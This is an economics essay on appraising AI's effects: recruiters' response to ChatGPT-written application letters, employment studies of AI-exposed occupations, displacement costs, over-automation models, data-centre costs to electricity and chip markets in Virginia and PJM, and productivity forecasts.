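In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) gave 137 students in the Netherlands an hour to write application letters to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo, and randomly allowed some of them to use ChatGPT. Real recruiters who didn't know about the experiment rated the ChatGPT group's letters 0.22 standard deviations higher, and the weakest letters improved most. The recruiters were not clearly more likely to offer those students an interview. ChatGPT had mainly improved the openings and closings, while the recruiters cared most about applicants' motivation and how clearly they wrote.

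This suggests that the parts of a letter AI can't write well still carry a signal. But the sample was small enough to miss a moderate effect on interviews, and the students used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. If newer models can also write a convincing paragraph about motivation, that paragraph may become less useful too.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues then showed some of the letters to 401 other recruiters. Those who were told which letters had AI help gave higher ratings to the best letters written without it, and were more willing to interview the applicants who wrote them. Recruiters who had to guess identified AI letters no better than chance. Labelling AI use might therefore restore some of the lost information, if applicants told the truth. In the researchers' model, AI letters reduce efficiency by up to 0.8%, close to Galdin and Silbert's 1%, although the model describes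 a different kind of labour market.

### How employers have responded

Employers on Freelancer.com now rely more on track records. In Galdin and Silbert's data, employers valued a reputation score one standard deviation higher as much as a bid about $28 lower before ChatGPT, and $46 lower by spring 2024. This helps employers but makes it harder for newcomers to win a first job. Cui and colleagues warn that where applicants have no track record, as in first jobs and college admissions, employers and colleges may have nothing else to rely on.

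In the Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin recommends live conversations, tests and short trial contracts. For example, an employer could hire someone for the first 10% of a project before committing to the rest. These methods take time, and Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* notes that firms sometimes have 250 or more candidates. Reading applications also takes longer. Based on averages in Galdin and Silbert's data, an employer who read every letter for a job would have read about 2,600 words before ChatGPT and about 6,900 afterwards. The simulation includes the writing time that workers save but not the extra screening that employers do, so the true loss may be larger than 1%.

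### Measuring the whole market

At face value, the estimate for users implies that the AI Bid Writer produced about 36 extra callbacks for every 1,000 letters. Some of those callbacks may have been taken from other applicants. To find out how many were new, an appraiser would have to count callbacks for everyone competing for the same jobs, including people who never used the tool. The effect on users can differ from the effect on all applicants, much as quitting TikTok alone differs from quitting with everyone else. The same problem affects studies that compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI.

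A platform could measure this by releasing a tool in randomly chosen job categories and comparing whole categories instead of individual workers. A contract that moved from one web designer to another would then cancel out. The platform would also need to record how well the jobs turned out and how much time both sides spent on applications, since these could get worse while the number of jobs filled stayed the same. Workers who bid in several categories might neglect the ones without the tool, and the comparison would then overstate its effect again. The platform could reduce this problem by grouping categories that share many applicants, but it would then have fewer groups to compare.

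## Employment in occupations exposed to AI

A platform can withhold an AI tool from some job categories and measure the effect, but nobody can do that to a national labour market, so economists compare occupations. They score each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do, and check whether jobs or pay in high-scoring occupations have fallen behind the rest. For one widely used set of scores, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could halve the time needed for each task in O*NET. A task counts in full if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software.

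### The missing intercept

Suppose a town has 1,000 copywriters and 1,000 receptionists, all earning $40,000 a year. When AI arrives, 200 copywriters lose their jobs and the rest take a 10% pay cut. All 200 find work as receptionists, but the extra applicants push receptionists' pay down by 6%.

| | Copywriters (exposed) | Receptionists (comparison) | Gap | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −20% | +20% | −40 points | No change |
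| Pay | −10% | −6% | −4 points | −7.6% |

Nobody is out of work and the average worker earns 7.6% less, but an economist who compared the two occupations would find a huge loss of jobs and a small loss of pay. The comparison exaggerates the job losses because it counts each move between occupations twice, as with the railroad and port counties. It understates the pay cut because the receptionists' pay fell too.

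This comparison would also miss a gain. If AI made the town richer too and added 8 percentage points to everyone's pay, copywriters would be down 2% and receptionists up 2%. The gap would still be 4 points, although the average worker would earn slightly more than before.

Most studies fit an equation of the form

change in pay = a + b × exposure

If copywriters have an exposure of 1 and receptionists 0, then b is −4% and a is −6%. Comparing the two occupations identifies b. The intercept, a, is the change in an occupation with no exposure, and it combines AI's effect on everyone with the effects of interest rates, immigration and whatever else happened at the time. Economists therefore call AI's economy-wide effect the missing intercept.

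Some of these shared effects may already be large enough to matter. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the boom in data centres and share prices has cut American unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. A busier economy helps waiters as well as programmers, so comparing employment in the two occupations would miss much of that gain.

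### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed comparison uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

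The study found no widespread job loss. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

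By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened. The 13% that the economists first published is not comparable because it came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to each firm. Employers are hiring fewer young people for these jobs but not dismissing more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage records, people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, and absent in those where people mostly work on tasks with it.

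The result depends heavily on one adjustment. The table shows how many percentage points employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusting for | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
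| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

After the adjustment for graduates, the gap is at most weakly significant. Employers may have lost interest in new graduates for other reasons, and the gap may be wrongly attributed to AI because graduates do the exposed jobs. But if AI caused the loss of interest, the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists are looking for. They can't tell which explanation is right. They also found that exposed and unexposed occupations diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, though by November 2022 exposed occupations were back to roughly their earlier position. They describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

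Even if AI caused the whole 19%, the number of lost jobs is unknown because of the missing intercept. Of every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 43 in the others. By June 2026 these numbers were 51 and 47, a total of 98. If the exposed occupations would have grown 10% like the rest without AI, they would now employ 63, and AI has eliminated 12 jobs for every 100 that young people held in November 2022. If instead both kinds of occupation would have shrunk by 2% without AI, the total would still be 98, and AI has moved about five young people into less exposed work without reducing the total number of jobs.

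Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether young workers were switching between exposure groups more than before, and found no meaningful change. But this check misses graduates who take a different first job than they otherwise would have, such as receptionist, because they haven't switched from another job. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, suggests that initial employment has fallen by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most exposed degrees. Their earnings have fallen by 13%, partly because more of them start in lower-paying industries.

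### Why other studies find less

The Danish economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found essentially no effect of ChatGPT on either through 2024, according to the research review in the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. Their margins of error were small enough to rule out effects of more than about 1%.

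This is good evidence that using a chatbot did not quickly change the earnings of employed Danes. It does not contradict the American payroll records, because people who already had jobs were safe in those records too. Humlum and Vestergaard also compared people within the same occupations, so if cheap AI text had lowered the pay of every journalist in Denmark equally, they would have found no effect. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone.

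The Budget Lab at Yale's analysis of the whole American labour market, dated 14 October 2026, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear sign that AI was changing the mix of occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). When the lab began this work in 2025, it measured change in the mix as the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old one. That share would be 10% in the town of copywriters and receptionists.

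National employment averages are a poor way to detect a shortage of first jobs. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so losing even 12 jobs for every 100 young workers would reduce total employment by only about 1%, a drop that ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide.

Researchers who look at young people directly still disagree. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when most graduates start looking for work. They found no significant rise among recent graduates compared with older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. But young people without degrees are a risky comparison group, because graduates who can't find office work may take jobs in shops and compete with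 them. Unemployment can then rise in both groups without the difference between them growing.

Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, particularly among the young. People in exposed occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, which fits the fall in hiring in the payroll data, but they are not losing their jobs faster.

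In their November review, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) call the labour-market effects so far "small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the change is still to come. They had done most of their analysis by June.

Programming is one of the narrow occupations exposed to AI. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, found that the number of American coders has grown much more slowly since ChatGPT appeared. It had been rising by just under 5% a year, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. Higher interest rates hit technology firms at the same time, so Crane and Soto adjusted for how each industry was doing. Growth still slowed after this adjustment,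 which suggests a cause specific to the occupation. The finding doesn't show how many people who would otherwise be coders found other work.

My tentative reading of these studies is that AI has probably made it harder for young people to get a first job in exposed occupations, and that nobody has measured how this affected total employment.

### Randomising areas as well as people

Researchers can measure spillovers if they plan for them. In a trial published in 2013, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a French programme in which private agencies helped unemployed young graduates find lasting jobs. An ordinary trial would have offered help to a random half of the graduates and compared them with the others. But if an agency helps its client get ahead of other applicants, it reduces their chances of being hired.

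The researchers therefore randomised twice. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of its eligible jobseekers to be offered help (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all). They then randomly chose which jobseekers in each area would receive the offer.

Suppose that 20% of graduates find a lasting job in areas without the programme. In areas where half are offered help, 22% of those offered it find one, as do 19% of the others. An ordinary trial comparing these two groups would report a gain of 3 points. Comparing both groups with the areas without the programme shows that the help raised the chances of those offered it by 2 points and lowered the others' by 1, so the average graduate gained half a point.

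The real trial had similar results. After eight months, graduates who had been offered help were more likely to have a lasting job, but this advantage later faded. It also came partly at the expense of graduates in the same areas who were not offered help, particularly where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

An economist could do the same with AI by giving subsidised tools and training to a different share of firms in each region. This would measure competition for local jobs, but copywriters sell to the whole country. If firms in Ohio start writing their own advertisements, agencies in Texas lose clients too, so Texas can't serve as an unaffected comparison. Comparing regions would also leave out effects on national prices, interest rates and share values, because these reach every region.

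### What a lost job costs

An appraisal has to put a monetary value on displacement without counting it twice. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who earned $50,000 a year with AI that costs $10,000 and does the same work. The clerk is unemployed for six months, receives $10,000 in benefits, and then takes a job that pays $40,000 a year.

| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Firm and its customers | +$40,000 | +$40,000 |
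| Clerk | −$20,000 | −$10,000 |
| Taxpayers | −$10,000 | 0 |
| Total | +$10,000 | +$30,000 |

The benefit payment is a transfer, so it reduces the clerk's loss and increases the taxpayers' loss by the same amount. If the new wage matches what the clerk produces, the total also equals the value of the new work minus the cost of the AI, or $20,000 − $10,000 in the first year. An analyst who assumed that the clerk immediately found an equally good job would estimate the gain at $40,000 every year. The table leaves out the value of the clerk's free time, which would reduce the loss, and the distress of losing a job, which would increase it.

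The size of the loss depends on how well people recover. Jacobson and Levy put it at two years' earnings for steel and car workers in the 1980s, which would be $100,000 for this clerk, or two and a half years of the firm's savings. If the clerk took a job that another applicant would have got, part of the loss falls on that applicant, who never worked for the firm.

If AI mainly reduces hiring, it harms people who start their careers in worse jobs, and lists of layoffs leave them out. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) models jobs that teach people skills for later ones, such as programming before software management. In the model, automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the same career ladder. Young people respond by choosing other careers, which narrows the resulting pay gap between occupations, so an appraisal based on that gap could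 miss much of the effect.

### Whether firms automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that firms ignore a further cost of displacement, which is that workers who lose their jobs spend less as customers. A firm that replaces its staff keeps all the savings, but its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

In their model, N identical firms each decide what share of their tasks to automate. If there are ten firms, and each can pay $100 per task to a worker or $30 to an AI company, automating a task saves $70. Displaced workers replace 30% of their lost income, and they had spent half their income in this industry, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by $35. The firm that automated the task loses only a tenth of that, $3.50. Automating also gets harder as a firm automates more tasks, with an added cost that rises steadily from nothing for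 the first task to $100 for the last.

Each firm stops when the next task would cost as much to automate as it saves, which is at 66.5% of tasks (70 − 3.5 = 66.5). If the ten firms could make a binding agreement, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35%. The general formula for the excess is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

where ℓ is the lost sales per task and k is the cost of automating the last one. Firms automate too much even if they foresee all of this, because each does best by automating whatever the others do. On these numbers, racing leaves each firm with a gain of about $1.16 for every task it performs, against $6.13 under an agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax equal to the sales each firm ignores, here $31.50 per automated task.

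Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas fix wages in their basic model and assume that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. They show that relaxing either assumption shrinks the problem without removing it. A more serious objection is that the lost sales are mostly a transfer. Firms in the basic model make the same amount of goods however much they automate, so when workers spend $35 less, the price falls and buyers as a group get the same goods for $35 less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and wages but leave out what buyers save.

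On these numbers firms do automate too much, but for a different reason. If the displaced workers' replacement income comes from new jobs, each worker produces $30 of goods elsewhere, and the AI costs $30, so society gains nothing from even the first automated task. The loss to society is the work of people who are idle, which the table for the clerk already counts. In the model a monopolist automates exactly the right amount, but here it would still automate 35% of its tasks with no benefit to society.

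The lost sales would be a real cost if prices were slow to fall and firms cut production instead, as they do in a recession. Central banks normally respond by cutting interest rates. The United States currently has the opposite problem, since Furman finds that the AI boom is adding to spending in an economy that was already near full employment.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, come close to the opposite conclusion about a tax. They ask what an AI company should charge if it cares about society as well as profit, and start from a standard rule for a monopolist:

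(price − cost) / price = M / ε

Here ε measures how strongly buyers react to the price, and M is 1 for a company that wants only profit. Caring about efficiency lowers M, because a lower price lets more people use the AI, while caring about disruption to workers raises it. Concern for the poor can raise or lower M, depending on whose work the AI replaces. If ε is 2 and a unit costs $10 to supply, a company that wants only profit charges $20. The price is $13.33 if M is 0.5 and $25 if M is 1.2.

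Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American jobs, imagining that AI could do each one at half the cost. In every job the efficiency gain far outweighed concerns about inequality, so a company that valued profit and welfare should charge less for the AI than a monopolist would. A company that cared only about profit and stable jobs should charge more at first, then less as workers moved to other occupations. One that cared equally about welfare and stability should start near the monopoly price and then lower it.

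Lehr and Restrepo oppose taxing AI because a monopolist's high price already slows automation. If the AI company charged the ten firms $50 per task instead of $30, each would stop automating at 46.5% rather than 66.5%. The argument weakens when several AI companies compete, and they say that worries about inequality and disruption then deserve more weight. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Lehr and Restrepo's measure of disruption counts falls in pay but not the lower prices those workers also get. It therefore describes what a cautious company might want to avoid, and an analyst should not add it to the earnings losses in an appraisal.

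## Data centres, electricity and memory chip prices

An appraisal has to estimate the cost of a deployment's inputs as well as the value of its outputs. The usual method multiplies the quantity of each input by its market price. That works for a firm buying a few servers, but by 2026 companies were building AI data centres fast enough to raise the price of memory chips and electricity for everyone else.

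### Transfers and real costs

Suppose factories can make at most 100 million memory modules a year, and makers of laptops and phones buy all of them at $20 each. Data centres then order 20 million, and the price rises to $30. At that price, the laptop and phone makers want only 80 million.

The real cost of the data centres' modules is the value other buyers would have got from them. Those buyers would have paid between $20 and $30 per module, so the average is about $25 and the total $500 million. The other buyers also pay $10 more for each of the 80 million modules they still buy, but this $800 million is a transfer to the chipmakers, because it uses no extra labour or materials.

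| Cost of the 20 million modules | Calculation ($ million) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| At the old price | 20 × 20 | 400 |
| What other users give up | 20 × 25 | 500 |
| At the new price, as in the data centres' accounts | 20 × 30 | 600 |
| To a country that imports all its modules | 500 + 100 × 10 | 1,500 |

If factories could expand, the data centres would take fewer modules from other users, and society would instead pay for the labour and machines needed to make more. Part of the price rise would then come from the higher cost of making the extra modules.

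An analyst who follows Harberger's third postulate ignores transfers, but the last row of the table shows why a government might count them. When the chipmakers are abroad, their gain doesn't offset anyone's loss at home, and the country pays three times as much for the same modules.

Transfers also matter under Freeman and Groom's income weights. If laptop buyers had half the income of the chipmakers' shareholders, the $800 million loss would count as about $1.9 billion.

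Distortions such as uneven sales taxes change the real cost of moving memory modules to data centres. Virginia charges ordinary buyers about 6% sales tax on a laptop but exempts most data centre equipment. A buyer who gives up a module priced at $25 was willing to pay $26.50 including tax, so each module that moves to a data centre costs society $1.50 more than its price.

### What Federal Reserve economists found

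In their November review, Carollo and colleagues report that prices have surged for some goods that data centres need, such as memory chips. Software has also become more expensive, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. They say these effects have been large enough to raise headline inflation.

According to the review, as reported in 金融界's Chinese news article *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), companies announced over $1 trillion of new American data centres in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. In the economists' middle scenario, spending exceeds $880 billion a year by the end of 2027, over 2% of national output.

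The price of a group of consumer goods that includes computers, software and audio equipment rose almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3% a year for the previous three years. If that decline would have continued without the boom, the goods are about 11% more expensive than they would have been (1.08 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.11). Since January 2025, inflation has been about 5 percentage points higher in the consumer categories most exposed to data centres than in the typical category. As in the employment studies, this comparison misses any effect the boom has on all prices at once.

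Price indexes don't record the part of the cost that comes from delays. Some buyers of gas turbines, which power stations need, now wait more than five years instead of two. A hospital or factory bears this cost if it can't get power while it waits.

About half of data centre spending goes on imports, so the United States is partly in the position of the last row of the table. Two of the three largest memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean, and the Federal Reserve (2026) includes Korean export figures in the data it uses to track the boom. Furman estimates that the data centre buildout alone has raised American output by only about 0.3%, mainly because so much of the equipment is imported. In the third quarter of 2026, imports of computers and chips took about as much off measured growth as investment in computers and software added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for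 AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

Furman also finds that the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which holds back house building. An appraisal that counted data centre electricians' wages as a benefit would need to subtract the value of the houses they might otherwise have wired.

### An estimate of AI's effect on inflation

Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, tries to measure AI's effect on all prices. He combined AI patents, AI investment, the services of AI equipment and data centre activity into a quarterly index. He estimated how closely inflation moved with the index, after allowing for inflation's tendency to persist and some other common causes, and treated the part that moved with it as AI's contribution. Between 2007 and 2025, that contribution averaged about 0.2 percentage points a year, and it grew towards the end of the period.

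The figure depends on his measure of AI. It is close to 1 point when he uses only the services of AI equipment, and not distinguishable from zero when he uses only patents.

The larger problem is that AI investment grew quickly in the 2020s, when the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were also raising prices, and statistical controls may not fully separate their effects from any effect of AI. Abo-Zaid finds that after late 2022, producer prices rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in industries whose work involves more analysis and reasoning. But this comparison is based on what AI could do in an industry, not how much the industry used it, and such industries may have had other reasons to raise prices. Abo-Zaid also cites a European study in which industries that adopted more AI had lower producer price inflation.

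He projects that AI could raise long-run inflation by a percentage point or more over ten years. This would happen only if central banks tolerated the higher inflation, and most would raise interest rates instead.

Even a reliable estimate of the rise in general prices would not belong in an appraisal as a separate cost. If all prices and wages rise by 0.2%, people can still buy as much as before. The relevant change is the rise in the price of chips and power relative to other things, which an appraisal already includes if it costs them properly.

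### Virginia's study of its data centres

Northern Virginia has about 13% of the world's data centre capacity, more than any other place. In 2023 the state legislature's research body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), told its staff to study the industry. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) reports these yearly benefits, based on spending between the 2021 and 2023 financial years:

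| | Construction | Operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 59,000 | 15,000 | 74,000 |
| Of which direct | 35,000 | 4,400 | 39,400 |
| Labour income | $4.3bn | $1.2bn | $5.5bn |
| State output | $6.4bn | $2.7bn | $9.1bn |

Adding the last two rows would count wages twice, since output includes them. The totals are just over 1% of Virginia's employment and output. A typical data centre needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running, so most of the jobs last only as long as companies keep building. Companies spend about 20% of their investment on construction, and most of that money stays in the state. They spend 68% on equipment, which mostly comes from elsewhere.

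Researchers at the University of Virginia produced the estimates with IMPLAN, a commercial input-output model that works like Leontief and Duchin's. They first had to correct its mix of inputs, because the closest industry in the model spent less than 1% of its output on electricity, whereas power makes up about 40% of a data centre's running costs.

Input-output models assume that workers, land and power are available in any quantity at the current price. The estimate therefore counts all 28,000 construction jobs as a gain, as if none of the workers would otherwise have had a job. But one contractor told JLARC that data centres made up a third to a half of its current projects and almost two-thirds of its backlog, which suggests that builders were already scarce. If everyone counted in the total would otherwise have earned 90% as much, the workers' gain is $0.55 billion a year rather than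 $5.5 billion. Some of them may have gained more, since an electricians' union had expanded its apprenticeship classes from 300 people to 500.

The researchers allowed for another use of the state's money. Virginia exempts data centres from sales tax on their equipment, which saved the companies $928 million in 2023. JLARC estimates that every $1 million of this exemption brings 84 jobs, compared with 58 for the state's average incentive, and that the state gets back 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gives up. The cost has since grown to about $1 billion a year, and the exemption made up 53% of the state's spending on economic incentives over the ten years to 2024, according to JoJack (2025), in *JLARC*.

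The number of jobs the exemption brings depends on how many data centres would have come without it. Company representatives called it a key consideration, but they had an incentive to say so. JLARC says nobody can determine its importance precisely. At least 34 states offer something similar, so nationally, much of the exemption may pay companies to choose one state over another.

### Letting bills, land and the grid respond

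JLARC found that data centres currently pay the full cost of their electricity service. But it expects them to raise other customers' bills, because utilities will have to build plants and power lines quickly and scarce power will cost everyone more. Its consultants modelled the grid with and without new data centres, which gives a better baseline than last year's bill.

In 2023, a typical household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month paid $90 a month for generating and transmitting its power. If the state meets half the forecast demand, new data centres would add $14 a month by 2040, before inflation. Meeting all of it would add $33, or $37 if utilities also comply with the state's clean energy law. JLARC thinks that building enough to meet all the demand would be very difficult.

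Two million households each paying $14 more a month would lose $336 million a year, or $888 million at $37 a month. Workers gain $550 million if their next best jobs pay 90% as much. The comparison is rough because the industry would be larger by 2040 and employ more people, and because some of the higher bills would go to power companies with shareholders in Virginia.

Local tax revenue is a more certain benefit. Data centres provide 31% of Loudoun County's revenue, and the county has used the money to cut property tax rates. Data centres also need few public services because they employ few people.

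The cost of land in the appraisal can be large or small, depending on what else the site could be used for. If a data centre pays $200 million for a site that a house builder would have bought for $50 million, the real cost is $50 million and the other $150 million is a transfer to the landowner. JLARC gives the example of a 150-acre site with poor roads but a high-voltage line nearby, where a data centre might be the best use and little would be lost by building one.

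Grid connections are harder to value because utilities allocate them by queue. In July 2024 Dominion told customers that large new connections anywhere in its area would take one to three years longer than before. If a data centre ahead in the queue delays a factory by two years, and the factory would have added $20 million a year to the state's welfare, the $40 million in lost welfare is a cost of the data centre, though nobody records it in their accounts.

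### The dispute over capacity prices

Virginia belongs to PJM, the power market for much of the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year, and it pays them all the same price per megawatt. That price jumped from $28.92 a day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for the following year, and has been between $325 and $334 in the three auctions since, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The three latest prices would have been higher without a temporary cap.

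In July 2026 PJM bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity for 2028/29 at $325 per megawatt per day, a total of $16.4 billion (PJM, 2026). *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers* (Egan, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of that total to data centres. Over the last four auctions, the monitor attributed $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%, to data centres, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

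These figures compare the actual auction with one in which data centres add no demand, and they are easy to misread. Suppose a region needs 100 power plants with data centres and 95 without, and the offer from the last plant needed sets the price paid to every plant, which is $325 in the first case and $210 in the second. The total bill is $32,500 with data centres and $19,950 without, so data centres, which use 5% of the capacity, account for 39% of the bill. They pay only $1,625 of the $12,550 increase. Other customers pay the remaining $10,925, all of it to the owners of plants that would have run anyway. The real cost of the added demand is the cost of the five extra plants, around $1,340.

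A large transfer can still hurt the people who pay it. By JLARC's figures, an average household uses about 2.5 kilowatts. If its supplier had to buy that much capacity and passed on the full price, the household would pay about $25 a month at $325 per megawatt-day, compared with about $2 at $28.92. PJM notes that capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are only part of a bill. Customers of utilities that own power plants may get some of the money back.

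High prices are supposed to pay for new power plants, which would turn some of the transfer into a real cost and eventually bring prices down. New Jersey's investigators found that investors were holding back because they could not tell how much data centre demand would arrive or how PJM would change its rules. Utility Dive reports that the auction for 2027/28 fell about 6,520 megawatts short of PJM's reserve target, compared with about 210 the year before. When supply can't grow, part of the real cost is a higher risk of blackouts.

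Much of the demand is also only a forecast. In the 2027/28 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres, including $6.2 billion for ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If some of them never open, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

PJM has disputed the monitor's methods since the first expensive auction, which cost $14.7 billion. The monitor had calculated that different market rules would have cut the cost to between $6.7 billion and $12 billion. In an October reply, PJM (2024) defended the cost, saying that the rules the monitor had previously recommended would have raised it to $20.8 billion.

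That argument was about market rules, but it also affects how much of the price increase analysts can attribute to data centres. Suppose the price would have been $100 either without data centres or with them under different rules. Each cause explains $170 of the increase, and together they explain $340, although the price rose by only $241. Both calculations can be correct because each removes one cause and leaves the other in the baseline, so an analyst can't add the results or treat either as the only correct share.

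The monitor, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that PJM was "continuing to act like it's business as usual" while data centres changed the market.

### When growth can lower bills

Data centres can also make electricity cheaper for other people, because a grid has large costs that barely depend on how much power it carries. Suppose these costs are $1 billion a year and customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so they pay an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of demand. If serving it costs an extra $100 million a year, the average falls to 9.2 cents. If it costs an extra $300 million, the average rises to 10.8 cents. The average stays the same if the extra cost is $200 million, or 10 cents for each added kilowatt-hour.

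JLARC reports that in the past new customers, even large factories, did not normally raise other people's costs, because they arrived gradually and the grid had room for them. Virginia's electricity demand was also flat from 2006 to 2020. But meeting even half of the forecast demand would mean increasing generating capacity by 80% to 90% and transmission capacity by 36% by 2040, so the state is probably well past the break-even point.

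Utilities build for the peak, so they could build less if data centres used less power at the busiest times. JLARC's consultants estimated that covering 10% of data centre demand with batteries or backup generators during emergencies would free up 2,000 to 2,400 megawatts for the grid. In 2024, data centre companies in Virginia did not take part in schemes that pay for such reductions, because keeping their computers running was worth more to them than the utilities offered.

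Regulators can also make data centres pay more of the cost they cause, by charging them as a separate class of customer or by requiring a minimum payment so that households don't pay for lines that nobody uses. JLARC warns that this would not protect households from higher market prices. Turning data centres away would not protect them either if the data centres moved to another state in the PJM region and bought power from the same market. Refusing to host new data centres might therefore save a Virginia household much less than the $14 to $37 a month that they add to its bill.

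## Forecasts of AI's effect on national productivity

Companies are building data centres on this scale because they expect AI to make the rest of the economy more productive. Economists usually measure such a gain as a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour, capital and other inputs combined. In one well-known forecast, AI raises TFP by 0.66% over ten years, and in another by 6.8%. In a scenario published in September 2026, TFP rises by 13.4% by 2030. The forecasts use versions of the same calculation and differ mostly because of the numbers that go into it.

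### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a rule for economies without distortions. A small productivity gain in one industry raises national TFP by the size of that gain multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For gains in several industries, the analyst adds up the results:

change in national TFP = sum over industries of (sales ÷ GDP) × change in the industry's productivity

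Suppose a country's GDP is $2 billion a year and its bakeries sell $100 million of bread, or 5% of GDP. The bakers find a way to make 1% more bread from the same flour, ovens and labour. They can sell $1 million more bread, or make the same amount and release inputs worth $1 million to other industries. If every input is worth what it costs, the country gains about $1 million either way. That is 0.05% of GDP, which is the bakeries' 5% share multiplied by their 1% productivity gain. The same rule applies to losses. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending becomes 10% less productive, and national output falls by 2%.

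The sales share is enough, so the analyst doesn't need to know who supplies the bakers or what the released workers do next. But the rule is exact only for tiny changes, and it fails when inputs are worth more than they cost, as Hornbeck and Rotemberg argued for American factories.

### A formula with four numbers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to tasks instead of industries. A task's weight is its share of national output. AI can help with only some tasks, and firms will find it worth using on only some of those. Where they do use it, it cuts the labour cost of the task, and labour is only part of the total cost. The gain is therefore

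TFP gain = exposed share of output × share worth automating × saving on labour cost × labour's share of the cost

Acemoglu estimates that $200 of every $1,000 of output comes from tasks exposed to AI, and that AI is worth using on 23% of that, or $46. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the $46, or $24.61. AI saves 27% of that labour cost, which is $6.64, or 0.66% of output.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year, 2024, and got ten times as much. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two calculations side by side:

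| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of output | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

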